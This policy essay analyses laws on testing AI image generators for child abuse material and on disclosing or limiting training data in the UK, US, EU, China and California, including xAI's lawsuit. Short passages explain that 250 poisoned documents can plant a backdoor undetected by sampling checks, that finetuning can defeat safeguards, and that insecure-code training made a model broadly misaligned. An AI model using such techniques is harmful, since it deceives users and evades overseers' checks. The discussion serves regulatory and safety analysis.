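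On 12 November 2025, the UK government (2025) announced that it would let authorised organisations test models directly. The Crime and Policing Bill already contained a narrower power to authorise the investigation of abuse image generators. The new clauses covered technology more generally. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that they also applied to extreme pornography and to intimate images made or shared without consent.

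The bill became law on 29 April 2026 as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 111 allows the Secretary of State to create a legal defence for people the government has authorised to test technology. They may investigate whether someone made or adapted the technology to produce prohibited material, or whether anyone could use it to do so. The defence can cover making and possessing illegal images of children, among other offences. AISI expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations, such as AI developers and charities.

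The Act also provides defences for anyone who can prove that they handled an image generator to prevent or investigate crime, and for the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator Ofcom. A company might try to rely on the crime prevention defence, but it would have to prove its purpose after being charged. Advance authorisation offers much more certainty, especially to employees who might otherwise be prosecuted.

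The government may attach conditions to each authorisation, change those conditions, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. It may charge testers fees to cover its costs, and regulations may make breaking a condition a crime punishable by a fine. The Act still does not specify the conditions. In 2025, the government promised to assemble experts on AI and child safety to design safeguards for sensitive data, prevent leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing. AISI says it will work on these rules with the Home Office and consult companies, police, academics and child safety organisations.

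Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but the Secretary of State must make regulations before anyone is authorised, and section 252 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires both Houses of Parliament to approve a draft. The government does not appear to have made any regulations by autumn 2026, so developers probably still face the same legal risk as before. Many other sections of the Act did not take effect on 29 June, although Kingsley Napley (2026), a law firm, described the whole Act as doing so. One of them, still not in force in late August, makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a generator designed for abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years.

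The defence covers only testing and activities connected with testing, which would not obviously include training a detector on abuse images. It is also unclear whether a company that produced an illegal image in a test could keep it and use it to train the model to refuse similar requests. This matters because developers usually repair a model by training it on examples of its failures. The regulations could settle the question.

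### The United States and the European Union

US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess child abuse images and seems to have no equivalent of the British authorisation scheme. Its defence for accidental possession covers someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, so it is little help to a team that plans to run thousands of test prompts. Online companies must report apparent abuse images they find to the national centre, but this duty doesn't permit them to generate more.

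The legal status of a generated image is also less certain in the US. The Supreme Court struck down part of a ban on computer-generated images in 2002, and Congress then passed a narrower ban. Testers can't know before a test whether the images it produces will be legal, because that may depend on how realistic they are, whether they resemble an actual child and whether a court would find them obscene.

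A 2011 EU directive requires member states to criminalise possession "without right". This wording allows national defences, and the directive's introduction mentions scientific purposes and criminal investigations by authorities. A tester's legal position may therefore depend on the country, and a company with engineers in several countries would have to check the law in each. In 2024, the European Commission proposed replacing the directive. The IWF (2026) has urged the EU to act on AI-generated abuse images.

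Some advocates of legal protection want it to cover more people than the British scheme would. In January 2026, BILETA (2026), an association of technology law academics, called on the UK to create "safe harbours" for researchers who test high-risk models by trying to make them misbehave. The proposal did not focus on abuse images. A safe harbour would normally protect anyone who followed published rules, while the British defence protects only people the government has approved. Outsiders such as Thiel's team, which worked independently of LAION and the companies that used its data, might struggle to get approval, particularly to test a product whose maker objected.

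Still, advance approval seems better for this material. A safe harbour open to anyone would let offenders claim to be researchers, and police would have to check each claim. The government could help independent researchers by reserving some authorisations for them and deciding applications quickly.

### Objections to an exemption

The most basic objection is that testers would create more illegal images, possibly including some that resemble real children, and that some might leak. Testers can reduce this risk by working on isolated computers, having a detector score each result so that people rarely need to look, and deleting the images at once. They would also create few images compared with offenders. The IWF assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge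 40%* (2026). These figures count only what the IWF's analysts found and assessed, so the real total is higher.

A second worry is that somebody will abuse the authorisation. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) justifies allowing criminal fines by noting that a tester might seriously breach the safety conditions. A fine seems light compared with the prison sentences for the underlying offences. A tester who went beyond the authorisation should lose the defence and face charges for those offences too, but the regulations need to make this clear.

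Parliament will approve the general rules but not the individual testers or the conditions placed on them. The memorandum's justification is that choosing testers is essentially administrative and that delays could leave gaps in testing. That is reasonable for technical details, but the public also has an interest in knowing who holds such an unusual permission. Publishing the names of authorised organisations and details of any breaches would provide some scrutiny without slowing authorisation.

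Child safety campaigners mostly object that the measure does too little. The IWF welcomed it as a potentially "vital step", but the NSPCC, a British children's charity, wants testing to be compulsory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* (2025). Under section 111, a company can decline to test its model, and the careless developers who most need testing are the least likely to apply. A company whose model fails a test can still release it.

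The government can reply that the defence has to come first, because it could hardly require a test that is illegal to perform. The Act also gives ministers a separate power to impose duties on AI services over illegal content, and they must report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have already put draft regulations before Parliament. Compulsory testing would still have limited value for open-weight image generators, because an offender can download a model that passed every test before release and finetune it on illegal images. Testers could check how easily finetuning defeats a model's safeguards, but to do so realistically they would need permission to train on the images as well.

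## Rules on which sources a developer may use

Most harmful material, unlike child abuse images, is legal to possess, so criminal law rarely stops anyone from training a model on it. Under newer regulations, China limits the sources that developers of public AI services may use, while the European Union and California let developers choose their sources but require them to publish a summary of their training data. Bengio and colleagues note that most efforts to manage AI risks are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to make some of them legal requirements.

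### China's limit on harmful sources

China's limit first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), by TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. The document supports government rules under which companies register public AI services. A company checks itself against the requirements, or hires an outside assessor, and submits the results when it registers. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China kept the same limit in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a full national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025.

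Under both documents, a developer must assess a source before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy information", the developer may not collect from that source. If the source passes, the developer collects the data and checks it again, and must leave the source out of training if more than 5% of the collected data is such information. The 2025 text specifies that both checks use random samples, and it defines a source as a domain name, a data provider, an open dataset or something similar.

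The developer then filters everything it has kept and checks the finished corpus. People review at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software using keywords or classifiers checks at least a tenth of the corpus, and at least 98% of that sample must be acceptable. The 2025 standard applies these checks separately to text, images, audio and video.

### How sampling error affects the 5% limit

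Suppose a developer wants to use a forum with two million posts and reads a random sample of 400. The forum passes if 20 or fewer are harmful. The standard error of the measured share, when the true share p is 5% and the sample size n is 400, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.05 × 0.95/400) ≈ 1.1 percentage points

A forum exactly at the limit will therefore usually measure between 3% and 7%. A forum where 6% of the posts are harmful should fail, but it will pass a sample of this size nearly one time in four. The second check, on a fresh sample of 400 posts, reduces the chance that this forum passes both checks to about one in eighteen. But a forum with 4% harmful posts, which should pass, fails at least one of the two checks almost a quarter of the time.

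A larger sample reduces both errors. With 4,000 posts, the forum at 6% passes less than 1% of the time, and the forum at 4% almost always passes. But neither Chinese document sets a minimum sample size for a source, so a developer who wants to use a borderline forum has a reason to sample only a few posts.

A larger sample does not correct for errors in judging which posts are harmful. In one comparison with human judges, Perspective missed roughly a third of the harmful posts. If a classifier missed a third and made no other mistakes, it would measure a forum with 7% harmful posts at 4.7%. That forum would probably pass even if the developer ran the classifier on every post.

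Perspective rated 37% of the posts in the /pol/ archive toxic, so the archive would easily fail if the assessors even roughly agreed. But the limit applies to a whole domain as one source, so a small hate board on a very large website could pass because thousands of harmless pages would lower the average. The developer would then have to rely on the filter to remove the board's posts.

The check on the finished corpus is more precise because its sample size is fixed. Even so, a corpus of a billion documents could contain 20 million harmful ones and still meet the stricter 98% mark. That may be tolerable if the aim is to stop a model from learning mainly from abusive text. But the check offers almost no protection against poisoning, because Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor, and a random sample of 4,000 would almost certainly miss all of them. The 2025 standard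 separately calls for developers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors.

### What China counts as harmful

Both documents list 29 kinds of content that count towards the 5%. Many would appear on almost any list of harmful content, such as the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity, and discrimination by sex or age. Others cover breaches of copyright, trade secrets and privacy. The first group, violations of "socialist core values", also includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the country's image, and undermining national unity or social stability.

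Under these political categories, much peaceful criticism counts toward the same total as terrorist propaganda. An essay supporting Taiwanese independence could count, as could an accurate report on police abuses if an assessor thinks it harms the country's image. If 6% of a foreign newspaper's articles fall into such categories, the developer has to reject the whole newspaper, including its science and sports pages. TC260 went further in 2024 and banned any use of information that China's cybersecurity rules block. The 2025 standard's section on training data omits that ban, though the 5% limit and the filter would exclude much of the same material.

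The rules do not allow a model to avoid politics altogether. In TC260's tests, it may refuse at most 5% of a set of acceptable questions, which must include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. A developer that has removed much of the criticism of these subjects from its training data must therefore still supply a model that talks about them. The same document tells developers to guide their models towards "positive" content. Such a model could give a one-sided answer even if nobody instructed it to lie about a particular event.

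The list is less complete on technical dangers. It has no category for insecure code, which made GPT-4o broadly misaligned in experiments by Betley and colleagues, or for accurate research on viruses. TC260 does tell companies to watch for the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. An assessor might also classify some of this material under national security, but a lawful virology paper would probably pass.

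Harmful examples can also help make models safer, but the standard only partly provides for this. It calls for labelled datasets covering all 31 of its risks (the 29, plus inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine), to be used for safety finetuning and preferably stored separately. It also requires developers to filter all training data, with no explicit exception for these datasets. A sensible assessor would presumably allow a harmful request paired with a refusal. The standard does not cover research on models that are not offered to the public.

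It is hard to know how strictly China applies these rules. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the translation of the 2025 standard, says it is unclear whether the standard's stricter measures can be enforced, given how fast Chinese companies compete and release models. Several of those companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, helped draft the standard. Under the 2024 document, a company that misses a requirement can explain why and describe how it plans to meet it, and is then assessed as having "partially met" the requirements.

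### The European Union's training summary

The EU's AI Act (2024) sets no limit on the share of harmful content in a source. Article 53 requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's other documentation requirements but must still publish a summary.

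The European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. A developer has to name each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data it used of one type, such as text. It also has to list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken, though small companies can list fewer. It describes licensed data, users' data and machine-generated data in more general terms, and explains how it tried to keep out illegal content, for example with keyword lists or classifiers.

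Whether a developer has to name a harmful source in its summary can depend on how the developer obtained it. The /pol/ archive has 134.5 million posts. If they average 30 tokens each, that is about 4 billion tokens, or 0.04% of a 10-trillion-token public text collection. A developer who downloaded the archive as a dataset would not have to name it, but one who scraped 4chan directly would probably have to list the domain, because a web crawl covers a huge number of small sites, so 4chan would easily rank in the top tenth.

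Even when a domain is listed, readers learn little about the data taken from it. An entry for Reddit would not show whether the text came from a cookery forum or from the banned communities used for HateBERT, or whether the developer collected abusive content deliberately or by accident. The question about illegal content doesn't cover lawful conspiracy theories or virology papers. These gaps are understandable, since the Act presents the summary mainly as a way for copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest to exercise their rights.

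It is too early to judge how well developers have complied, because the Commission could not fine companies over these duties until August 2026 and many older models don't yet need a summary.

### California's AB 2013

California passed a disclosure law, AB 2013, in September 2024. *Civil Code section 3111*, as published by Public.Law, requires developers to post documentation about their training data before making a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians. The first deadline was 1 January 2026, and the law covers systems released since the start of 2022.

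*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the documentation must cover 12 topics. These include who owns or supplied the datasets, how many data points they contain, how the data serves the system's purpose, whether the developer cleaned it and why, and when it was collected. Others concern copyright, personal information and synthetic data. None covers whether a dataset is hateful, false or dangerous.

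The answers about sources and purpose could still show that a developer chose harmful data deliberately. If a developer like Kilcher had to fill in the documentation honestly, he would name 4chan as his source and say that he wanted the model to write like its users. But a large company mixing thousands of sources could describe the same posts as public internet data.

The law allows this vagueness because it requires a "high-level summary" and, as Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* notes, does not define the term. An earlier version of the bill required a description of each dataset. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup writes that legislators loosened the wording partly because a company's selection of data might itself be a trade secret. The firm doubts that a single summary of all the datasets satisfies the law's purpose, since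 a bare list of sources need not show which supplier provided which dataset.

The large companies have chosen the looser reading. OpenAI's disclosure groups its data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says collection began around 2018. xAI's disclosure is similarly general, according to Popular AI. Categories this broad can't show whether xAI trained Grok on the "divisive facts" that Musk requested in 2025. Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI’s Lawsuit* says Anthropic and OpenAI are complying with the law, but the magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI for using its articles and presumably wants fuller disclosure.

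AB 2013 contains no penalties, so California would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition. The state's justice department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty. A few systems are exempt, such as those used only for security tasks like detecting security incidents (Jones Day, *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models*, 2025). That exemption could cover a generative system built to find hackers, even if its makers trained it on criminal forums.

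### xAI's challenge to the law

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the first deadline. Its main argument is that the law forces it to speak about how it builds Grok, in breach of the First Amendment. It adds that California discriminates against its viewpoint, that the law is too vague, and that publishing trade secrets would amount to taking its property. Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, quotes the complaint's description of AB 2013 as "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

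In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, he accepted that xAI faced a credible threat of enforcement because the state would not rule it out. But he found the trade-secret claim too abstract. In the order, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he criticises the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

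xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The outcome may depend on how closely the judges decide to examine the law. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes three possibilities. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which few disclosure laws would survive. Bernal applied an intermediate test that requires the state to have a valid interest in the information. California prefers a still looser one, on the ground that the summaries are plain facts about a product. A broad win for xAI could also endanger other states' AI transparency laws, including New York's RAISE Act.

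The appeal judges heard the case on 18 November 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that they seemed sceptical of xAI and mentioned recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reports that the court had published no decision by 28 November. Developers have to comply in the meantime. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so xAI could continue its case even if it lost.

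Some free-speech advocates support California. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that AI companies control nearly all information about how their systems work, and that disclosure helps people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the summary to an ingredient label. They point out that the public learned about child abuse images in a widely used training dataset only because outsiders could inspect it. Rashkovich works for a legal group that has filed a brief in the case.

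MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) summarises a brief in which two AI policy groups and several researchers argue that undisclosed data can conceal illegal material. That is true, but vaguely disclosed data can conceal it too. Their example, the Stanford researchers' discovery of links to such material in LAION-5B, supports a stronger rule than AB 2013. The Stanford researchers found the links because LAION had published the dataset itself. A summary would have helped them only if it named LAION-5B, and a description such as "publicly available images with captions" would not have been enough.

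xAI's worry about competitors also grows with the level of detail. It argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. Legislators could reduce the conflict by asking narrower questions, such as whether the developer knowingly used a forum known for hatred and how it tested the resulting model. The answers would reveal little of commercial value. They would be harder to defend in court, though, because American judges are more willing to let a state demand neutral facts than a company's judgement that its own data is hateful.

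### Retrieval and altered open-weight models

None of these rules limits which documents a model can read while answering, or requires developers to disclose them. The Chinese standard defines training data as data used directly as input for training. AB 2013 covers data the developer used "to train" a system, and the EU template leaves out retrieved documents unless the model learns from them. So none of the three would cover the X posts that xAI blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler.

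China regulates retrieval indirectly by setting standards for answers. The 2025 standard requires at least 90% of sampled output to be free of the listed risks, so a chatbot that repeats hateful posts could fail. However, the test uses the developer's own question bank, which might not include a question that leads the chatbot to retrieve a thread of neo-Nazi posts.

The rules differ more on people who finetune somebody else's open-weight model:

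| Rule | Documents read while answering | Someone who finetunes an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| China's standard | No source limit, but rules on output apply | Covered if they offer a public service |
| EU training summary | Not covered | Covered only after very extensive retraining |
| California's AB 2013 | Not covered | Covered if the change is substantial and the public can use the result |

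In China, anyone who finetunes a model and offers it to the public through an app has the same duties as any other provider. The 2024 document also required them to start from a model registered with the authorities. Someone who only uploads the parameters probably isn't providing a service as the standard defines it.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a finetuner as a new provider only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Finetuning can change a model's answers about vaccines with far less than that. If the 100,000 Natural News articles used to train Mike Adams's chatbot Neo average 1,000 tokens, they total 100 million tokens. Computing power grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so if the original model was trained on 15 trillion, Adams would have to train on about 5 trillion to cross the threshold,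 which is 50,000 times as many as one pass through the articles.

California's law is much better suited to this case. The law counts finetuning as a substantial modification if the finetuning materially changes what a system does or how well it performs, and it has no minimum company size or general exemption for open-weight models. An individual who publishes a successor to GPT-4chan would therefore probably have to name the source of the finetuning data. But the duty covers the data "used by the developer", which suggests that a finetuner need not describe the original model's pretraining data. To enforce the duty, the state would also have to find the finetuner, who may be anonymous or live abroad.

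### What hosting platforms allow

Finetuners usually publish their models on sites such as Hugging Face, which can remove a model worldwide without going to court. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits material including illegal content, sexual content involving children and content that promotes hatred. Hugging Face also considers where a model or dataset came from, how its makers handle it and how people use it. The policy has no equivalent of China's 5% limit.

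That lets moderators treat similar data differently. Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan but hosts HateBERT, which can't hold a conversation. A flat ban on hateful training data would have removed both. But this discretion makes decisions hard for developers to predict. For example, someone published ChanMalion, which is partly GPT-4chan, on the same site.

Other platforms also judge material mainly by how it is used. GitHub lets researchers share malware and code that exploits security flaws, but forbids them to use its service to support an attack. Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, went further in May 2025 and banned models made to depict real people. This is close to a rule about training data, because people usually make such a model by finetuning a generator on pictures of the person. The ban is fairly easy to enforce, since uploaders tend to advertise whose likeness a model can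 produce.

Developers of a model that breaks a platform's rules can still host it themselves, as Gab does with Arya. Platforms can make harmful models harder to find and require downloaders to identify themselves, but they have little power over a developer with its own website and audience.

### Classifying systems by their training data

The AI Act imposes its strictest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk, and it classifies most of them by what the provider intends them to do. Kremidas-Courtney argues that this lets a chatbot like Neo "slip through the cracks" if its provider claims a neutral or educational purpose. He wants the law to also consider a system's function and training data. He would have regulators audit these systems and trace where their data came from instead of trusting developers' statements. He also suggests requiring chatbots to disclose their ideological bias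 and show users other points of view.

His proposal addresses a real weakness, because a developer can write any purpose on a form. Training data is harder to fake, and a model finetuned on 100,000 articles from one conspiracy site is unlikely to be a neutral health adviser. Tracing the data would be difficult if the developer refused to cooperate, but it would still be easy to ask the chatbot about vaccines.

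The proposal's biggest problem is that officials would have to decide which lawful sources are harmful. Natural News may be an easy case, but a party newspaper, a religious site or a forum about vaccine injuries is much harder. China's list, which includes threats to social stability and the government's image, shows how broad such a category can become. A court could also object if a developer faced heavier duties because of the opinions in its data. xAI already claims viewpoint discrimination over a law that only requires every developer to answer the same 12 questions, and a high-risk label for disfavoured sources would make that claim far stronger.

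Researchers would also have reason to worry, because DarkBERT and HateBERT would look far more dangerous than they are if judged only by their training data. Kremidas-Courtney's proposal partly addresses this by considering a system's function as well. The law would need to give function enough weight that a university training a hate-speech detector doesn't face the same paperwork as a propagandist.

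The experimental evidence poses a problem for any fixed list of bad sources. Li's models were easier to detoxify when pretraining included some 4chan data, and Maini's were safer when trained on rewritten versions of harmful pages. Training on insecure code made GPT-4o broadly misaligned only when the users in the examples hadn't asked for insecure code. A regulator who knew only the original source of the data would have misclassified each of these models or been unable to tell them apart.

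Grading by data makes more sense for dangerous facts, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose for biology. The use of hateful or false material is a better reason to test a system than to conclude that it is dangerous. A regulator could require a developer who deliberately finetunes a public chatbot on such material to publish the chatbot's answers to a standard set of questions, with and without its system prompt. Arya would be a reason to apply the same test more widely. Gab's instructions alone could explain Arya's Holocaust denial, so a rule triggered by training data might not cover it.
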